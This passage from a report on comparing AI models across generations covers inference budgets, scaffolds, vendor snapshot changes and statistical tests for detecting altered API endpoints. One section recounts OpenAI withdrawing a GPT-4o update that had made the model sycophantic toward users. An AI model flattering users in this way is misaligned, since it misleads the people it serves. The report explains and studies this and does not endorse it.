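The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested models as graders of proofs. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens as at its default, and the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61, but its agreement with the reference verdicts stayed at 84%. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at extra-high. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts its reasoning length automatically and doesn't accept a manual reasoning budget, so evaluators can't match it to another model on that setting. Two models that both have a "high" setting may also use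 different amounts of computation at that setting.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The most thorough evidence on how budgets affect comparisons between generations comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. These are successive flagships from two developers, so the tier stays the same.

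All six models used the same scaffold and ran at a high effort setting, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per step. Each run had a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

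McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at the full budget with the score at the budget testers typically allow. Where published budgets varied, they used the largest.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
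| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The margins on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about 1.4 problems. The problems come from the public part of the benchmark, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

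The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because of the starting budget chosen. Published budgets range from about 0.5 to 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and from 0.9 to 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench. A tester who uses a budget at the low end of either range could miss a much larger gain than the table suggests. The starting budget doesn't explain the small gain on HealthBench, where the typical budget is tiny and one 600 times as large still added almost nothing.

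Some of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from extra guesses. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later changed its answer. The gain was 15.5 points when the software marked each answer and 8.3 points when it did not. Programmers often have automatic tests that can mark a model's attempts, but people asking difficult history questions usually don't have anything similar.

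### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, or because it solves the same tasks with fewer tokens or more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

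For each benchmark, they fitted a regression on model release date and task difficulty. They scaled the dates so that the date coefficient gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest. They also included a set of cybersecurity challenges that the institute had given to ten models. The efficiency coefficients are in logarithms, and the table converts them into percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
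|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | no clear change | +60.5 |
| Cybersecurity challenges | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | no clear change | +22.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | +9.7 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer generations improved mainly in reach and reliability. This describes the FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam results well, but understates the improvement in cybersecurity, where the newest model needed about a quarter of the tokens. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could hide reductions in token use on easier ones, but a check on tasks that every model had solved gave similar results.

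The study's most important claim for comparing generations is that fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do. If so, newer models should gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The rank correlation between release date and this gain was 0.94 on the cybersecurity challenges, 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means that 12 of the 15 pairs are in the expected order. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The claim therefore has strong support in cybersecurity, weaker support on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and little on the other three benchmarks.

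Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets. Their curves therefore seem mostly to have stayed above those of older models, with the gap widening as the budget grew, rather than crossing them as in the invented example. If so, a small-budget test would still rank the generations correctly but would underestimate the gap between them.

Scores also depend on how testers divide the token budget. Splitting the same total among ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. Newer models tended to benefit less from this split on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Tests that allow many short attempts therefore tend to make progress between generations look smaller.

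### The scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, now tests models in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup uses the vendor's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarise long conversations.

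GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score and the cost of the run at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
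| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra-high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Changing the effort level moved the score by as much as 45 points with the standard setup but by only 3 with the adapted one, so the effect of effort depends heavily on the setup. Maximum effort was the cheapest level in both columns, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. The effort level is therefore a poor predictor of what a test will cost.

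A comparison between generations can easily mix the two setups. ARC Prize's general results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% with the standard setup and GPT-6 at 99.95% with the adapted one, a difference of 92 points. With the standard setup for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points.

That is still a very large improvement, even allowing for the adapted setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is about 62 points higher, although it comes from a different set of games.

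OpenAI argues that testers should use these features because its own products do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard setup, saying that leaving out vendor-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The adapted score is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's software, while the standard score is better for comparing vendors. However, the standard score can penalise a model for losing information that its developer trained it to rely on.

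The problem extends well beyond ARC-AGI-3, because testers usually run newer models with newer scaffolds. To get around this, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, searched the hardest group of tasks in METR's long-task data for a scaffold that had been used on models from both before and after September 2024. Limiting the comparison to a shared scaffold left only one of the later models. Because the METR data could not separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds, they turned to LiveCodeBench, where models write programs without a scaffold.

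### Output limits and answer extraction

A limit on answer length can affect a score even more than the scaffold does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set and changed only the maximum number of tokens per answer.

| Output limit (tokens) | Score | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
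| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A limit of eight tokens is unrealistic for a mathematics problem, but a limit of 256 could plausibly remain from when models gave short answers. In a separate run with thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens on its working, never began its final answer and scored 8.4%. Old limits therefore lower scores most for newer models that reason at length. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops rising.

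Output limits can also change how models rank. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 44 configurations with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the score by a median of 4.5 points and used 3.7 times as much energy on average, but eight configurations scored lower with thinking on. The output limit accounts for at least part of these drops, and raising it changed which models ranked higher.

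The same answers can receive different scores depending on how the final number is extracted. Verma applied three extraction rules to one saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers, and the scores ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

### Three ways to match budgets

The simplest rule is to give each model the same number of tokens. This tends to favour flagships, because a larger model does more computation per token and usually costs more per token. It also favours models that write concisely. Two models of similar size do roughly the same amount of computation for the same number of tokens, so the rule is most useful within a tier.

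Matching models on cost instead favours lower tiers. At the prices in the background section, one dollar buys 20,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Astra and 2 million from GPT-6 Luna. Luna could use the extra tokens for longer reasoning or many more attempts. This advantage is largest on tests like Humanity's Last Exam, where extra attempts help, and small when a model soon stops improving. Prices also include the vendor's profit margin, so a price cut can change the result even though the models stay the same.

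The third rule compares models at their best settings, whatever the cost. This usually favours flagships, and it favours newer models when they make better use of a large budget. It suits a safety evaluator who needs to know what a well-funded user could achieve.

On the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from several benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at maximum effort. Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable used 78,000 and cost $7.63. Comparing each model at its best setting therefore gives a tie, but Astra wins if the budget is $3.26 or 27,000 tokens per task.

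The choice of rule also changes the gain from one OpenAI flagship to the next. At maximum effort, Astra scored 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Astra cost $3.26 per task, about 60% more than Sol, which therefore cost roughly $2. Astra's lower effort levels cost as little as $0.82, and all its levels are on the cost frontier, meaning that no other tested model or setting scored as high for less money. An Astra setting that cost $2 would therefore score at least 47 but less than 53, so the gain at equal cost is less than six points. The gain at equal tokens is probably larger than the gain at equal cost, because Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol.

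McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations under one protocol across a wide, shared range of budgets. This avoids choosing a single budget, but readers can seldom make such a comparison from published scores. Of the 61 sources in their survey, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit.

### Counting settings as models

When testers run a model at several effort levels, an analyst has to decide whether the results count as one model or several. GPT-6 Astra's six scores with the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup average 44.7%, 18 points below its best. Entering all six as separate models would pull down the new generation's average and give OpenAI six times the weight of a developer whose model appears once.

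Separate entries for one model also make a sample look larger than it is. Meng and colleagues point this out in their LiveCodeBench data, which have 66 rows but only 57 distinct models. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini each appear at low, medium and high effort, and three other models appear with and without thinking. Rows for the same model share strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence.

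The duplicates did little harm in this case. Meng and colleagues estimated how much better models released since September 2024 do on the hardest problems than their results on easier ones predict. Merging the duplicates changed the estimate from 0.45 to 0.44 logits (units of log-odds), and the 95% interval, from 0.13 to 0.64, still excluded zero. Duplicates could matter much more in a smaller dataset, or in one where only the newest models appear at many settings.

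Separate entries for each effort level are useful for studying effort itself. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, treats each pairing of a model and an effort level as a separate test-taker to measure what each extra level adds. Moving from medium to high effort helped most with logical reasoning and about half as much with world knowledge. For comparisons between generations, each model's entries need to stay linked. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins each model's effort levels with a line, so readers can compare whole curves.

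## Rolling vendor updates: one name, several systems

Vendors change the system served under a model's name, so two tests run a month apart can measure different systems even if the tester fixes the effort level, budget and scaffold.

Sometimes the vendor replaces a model's weights (its parameters) but keeps its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, each with new training, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model with new weights is effectively a new model, so a change in score may reflect a change in the developer's methods.

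A vendor can also keep the weights and change the serving configuration. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models on visual tasks on release day would have underrated them for a reason unrelated to their training.

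Finally, a vendor can change the router, which decides which model answers a request, or the system prompt, the standing instructions added to each conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that from March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead. The mini model scores 7.2 ECI points below GPT-5.4. A tester who ran a long list of questions in ChatGPT could have started with GPT-5.4 Thinking and finished with the mini model.

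### What pinning a snapshot fixes

If the vendor keeps its word, a snapshot requested through the API always has the same weights, but other parts of the system may change. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic among these parts. If a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

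Aliases give less protection, and vendors update them on different schedules. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its "latest" aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, so a study running that week could have switched models partway through. An OpenAI alias could stay on an old snapshot for much longer. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a list from late 2025 shows "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although a November 2024 snapshot existed. The list doesn't show when the alias began to point there. Readers of a paper that reports only "gpt-4o" may therefore be unable to tell which model it tested.

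Pinning also works only while the vendor offers the snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. However, it lists three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. GPT-5, one of the two models that fix the ECI scale, shuts down on 11 December 2026 under both its alias and its dated identifier. After that, testers will no longer be able to run it on new benchmarks through the standard API.

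OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, not the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. A firm that follows this advice changes generation and tier at the same time.

### How far scores move between snapshots

Epoch AI's table lists some successive versions of a model separately, which gives an idea of how much a name can hide.

| Model | Version | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 140.8 | 136.8 to 142.8 |
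| | May 2025 | 142.3 | 140.1 to 143.5 |
| | June 2025 | 140.5 | 137.6 to 142.1 |
| | September 2025 | 143.4 | 139.7 to 146.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| | June 2023 | 121.9 | 116.0 to 124.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| | August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1 to 130.7 |
| | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
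| | March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0 to 138.7 |

The versions of each model have overlapping intervals. A true score of 141 would fit all four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these figures can't show that Flash improved between April and September. GPT-4 has the largest change in the table, a drop of 4.3 points, but its intervals are also among the widest.

The differences are still big enough to affect a comparison between generations. Gemini 3 Flash scores 151.7, which is 11.2 points above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 8.4 above the September version. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.0 points without a new version number, slightly more than OpenAI's flagship gained from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

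When several testers have run the same version, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and inference providers. This reduces the effect of one faulty endpoint (a model as served by a particular provider). The index therefore describes a version's best recorded performance, which may be better than what an ordinary customer got that month.

A general index can also barely change while performance on one task changes sharply. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on predicting a material's band gap, which determines how well it conducts electricity. One model's typical error shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day, which the study attributes to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024. The third GPT-4o snapshot in the table was released that day, and its ECI score is only 0.3 points higher than the previous snapshot's.

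### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known argument about a rolling update began in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied this, but the figures seemed to prove the users right.

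But all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* with a test of 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, none of the four models was checking for divisors. The March version of GPT-4 would list the primes to try and then assert, without dividing, that none of them worked. The original test had therefore measured a change in each model's default answer.

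Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model is able to do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models gain their capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheap fine-tuning that vendors do regularly can bring out or suppress those capabilities. On this view, updates should change behaviour a great deal and capability very little. This part of the argument now holds up less well than the rest, because developers do much more training after pretraining. In Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3, for example, reinforcement learning alone added more than 12 points on AIME 2024.

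Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This does little to rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two sets of composites were very different. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which can be recognised from the last digit because they are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to remove such shortcuts. A model that answered "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5, and "prime" for the rest, would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly GPT-4's March score. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, which yields about 50% on any test split evenly between primes and composites.

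The revised scores therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation but don't prove it. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct.

Their better evidence is about how GPT-4 followed instructions. When told to think step by step, the model gave answers averaging 638 characters in March and four in June. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made practically no difference in June (51.0% without it and 51.1% with it). Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers.

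The same thing happened on a second task, counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 10 and then 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from about 2,164 characters to ten. This task has no yes-or-no default, so people who relied on that prompt evidently got worse results. A test with a single fixed prompt can't show whether the June version was still capable of doing the sums if a different prompt made it write them out.

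Benchmarks measure behaviour, and testers infer capability from it. When an evaluator reuses an old prompt on a new model, the score may fall or rise because the model responds differently to the prompt, even if its capability hasn't changed. GPT-3.5 followed the step-by-step instruction in both months, but in March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, so its stated answer was wrong even when its reasoning reached the right one. Much of its apparent gain may come from giving the answer after the reasoning.

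The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined but suggested that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023). Vendors have since published more about their changes, particularly after something went wrong.

### Vendors' accounts of what went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old weights, then the new weights, then the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again.

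Before the launch, OpenAI's tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. One suspected cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This large change in behaviour hardly showed up in the usual evaluations, unlike in the prime-number test, where scores changed enormously though the model may have lost little ability.

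The faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 involved the serving configuration. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account of three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
- A misconfiguration corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
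- A compiler bug affected the choice of tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that the second issue also affected Opus 3.

The routing error was harder to average out than the 16% figure suggests. If each misrouted answer scored 20 points lower, say, the average over all requests would fall by 3.2 points. But snowan's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* describes the routing as "sticky", so affected users kept getting degraded responses. One laboratory could have measured nearly the full 20-point loss and another none, even though both correctly reported the same model name and date.

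A more recent case involves product settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic first reduced the default reasoning effort to cut delays. It then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Later it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of responses. For someone using Claude Opus 4.6 with the default settings, the dates were as follows.

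| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Until 4 March | High | None |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Deleted reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Deleted reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | High | None |
| 16 to 20 April | High | Length limits |
| After 20 April | High | None |

These are five configurations in under seven weeks, all with the same model. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

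None of this affected the API or studies that sent their requests there. But a study that used Claude Code's default settings to compare Opus 4.6 in late March with Opus 4.7 in late April would also have compared medium effort with extra-high effort. Researchers could easily have credited the new generation with gains that came from the setting.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in ChatGPT. On 10 January 2026 it lowered the standard and light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies, but it unintentionally lowered the extended setting too, which it restored on 4 February. OpenAI also warns that thinking times are not directly comparable between models.

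These accounts come from companies with an interest in describing their problems as accidents. Anthropic, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The accounts are detailed enough to be credible about the faults they cover, but outsiders can't learn from them about changes that a vendor hasn't noticed or doesn't mention.

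### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

Rerunning a benchmark every week to look for changes is expensive, and chance differences between runs can easily hide a small change. Testing whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system is more efficient. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

The auditor first chooses some prompts, for instance 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue, and collects about ten answers to each from the endpoint. A second set of answers comes from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

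MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. a and a′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same system, answers match as often between the sets as within them, so the expected value is zero.

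The example from the distillation section shows how this works for one-token answers. The reference model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 86.7% of the time, "Sydney" 11.7% and "Tuesday" 1.6%. The altered model gives the same answers 78.7%, 10.7% and 10.7% of the time. Two answers from the reference model match 76.5% of the time, two from the altered model match 64.2% of the time, and one from each model match 69.6% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.765 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.696 = 0.015.

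To test whether such a value could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles all the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the value each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected typical changes such as quantisation or an added watermark about three times in four. It detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between closely related Llama models. It detected the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit parameters much less often.

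Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one failure at the 1% significance level they used. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

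An endpoint can fail the test without being worse. On a set of programming problems, the measured discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Together AI's endpoints passed even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. Closed models such as GPT-5 have no published weights for outsiders to compare with, so outsiders need answers saved earlier.

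A dishonest provider could also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise benchmark questions and treat them specially, or that randomly mix in answers from a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for such mixtures that uses prompts resembling normal traffic. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the model (*DiFR*, 2025), then ranks the endpoint's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Because the auditor needs a local copy, this method too works only for open models.

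Researchers who use resellers risk getting a different model from the one they requested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The models they served often behaved differently from the official versions, and sellers appeared to have misstated which model some endpoints were running.

### Cheap monitoring with log-probabilities

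Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to monitor endpoints at very low cost. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because rounding depends on how the server batches requests. The method therefore averages each token's value over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

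S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. In the Australian example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" each differ by 0.10 and "Tuesday" by 1.90, so S is 0.70. Most of that comes from "Tuesday", which the reference model writes less than 2% of the time. Someone who saw only finished answers would need many of them to notice the change.

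Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $146 with Gao and colleagues' test, and $332 with a set of 100 algebra questions. In trials on 290 deliberately altered models, log-probability tracking ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, against 87.8% for the algebra questions and 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper than the algebra questions, but its overall gain in accuracy over them is uncertain because the intervals for the two overlap.

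Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open models. That is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. They counted only large jumps, with S above 1.0, so the change in the Australian example would not have qualified and the true number is probably higher.

OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, although the average rate would predict about six changes. This is good evidence that OpenAI's pinned snapshots were more stable than most, at least against large changes. One GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure changed during the same period, so it matters which company serves a model.

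xAI and Fireworks did not reply when the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The method detects that something changed but not what. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means a superficial change to the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. The method also requires the vendor to provide log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them, and GPT-6 Astra does not provide them.

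Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get round this by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely to come next. A tiny change to the model can change which token ranks first, and this shows up in ordinary output. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones and performs about as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities. But it works best at a low temperature, where a model nearly always writes its most likely token. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, does not let users set the temperature either, so it is harder for outsiders to monitor than GPT-4.1 was.

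### What to record in a study that runs for weeks

At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has about a 9% chance of changing during a six-week study. With ten endpoints, the chance that at least one changes is about 63%, if the changes are independent. The risk is probably lower for pinned snapshots from OpenAI and higher for open models on third-party hosts.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* recommends reporting the exact version and the dates of evaluation, but the cases above call for more detail. The 2025 routing error varied by the hour, so testers should record the time of each request as well as the date. They should also record the provider, the effort setting, the token limit and, if they can see it, the full system prompt. For a product such as Claude Code, they should include the software version and the default settings on that day. For ChatGPT, they should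 include any notice that a smaller model has taken over.

If a team tests the old model in the first week and the new one in the fourth, any change to their shared software in between will look like a difference between generations. Alternating between the models avoids this. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) raises the problem that a fixed snapshot's performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week, and alternating helps with this too.

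Alternating doesn't help if only one endpoint changes. To detect such a change, a team can repeat a fixed set of control prompts throughout the study and apply Gao and colleagues' test to the answers. If the answers shift in, say, the third week, the team can analyse the results from before and after the shift separately instead of averaging two systems.

The most useful record is the complete set of prompts and answers. Chen and colleagues published theirs in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor quoted from it to show that GPT-4 had listed possible divisors without testing them. Once a vendor retires a snapshot, saved answers may be the only way to settle a dispute about how it behaved.

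## What a release date records, and what it leaves out

Capability trend charts plot each model's score against a date, nearly always the date the vendor announced the model. By then the model has usually existed for months. An earlier date would suit some questions better, but vendors rarely publish one.

### From data cutoff to release

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the newest text in the training data sets the model's data cutoff. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns the model into a usable assistant. The developer's staff usually use it first, then selected outsiders, then the public. The records for two OpenAI flagships show how uneven the gaps between these stages can be and how many dates are missing.

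| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Data cutoff | September 2021 | 30 April 2026 |
| End of pretraining | August 2022 | Not published |
| End of post-training | Not published | Not published |
| First internal use | Not published | Before release, date not published |
| Limited access | February 2023, in Microsoft's Bing | 3 September 2026 |
| Release to ChatGPT subscribers | 14 March 2023 | 4 to 5 September 2026 |
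| First later snapshot | 13 June 2023 | None listed |

GPT-4 was released in March 2023, seven months after its pretraining ended in August 2022. OpenAI (2023) wrote at the launch that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned, and elsewhere reported eight months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In August the model could continue a text, but it was not yet the assistant that people later tested, so August is too early a date for GPT-4's measured abilities. March is somewhat late, because Bing's users had already been talking to a version of the model for five weeks without knowing it.

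OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers gives a data cutoff about four months before release. In between, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made them broadly available to its staff as coding agents. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI also slowed the public release to add safety tests, after it concluded that Astra's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" level in its safety rules. Neither the system card nor the Axios article gives the length of the delay.

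### Releases in stages

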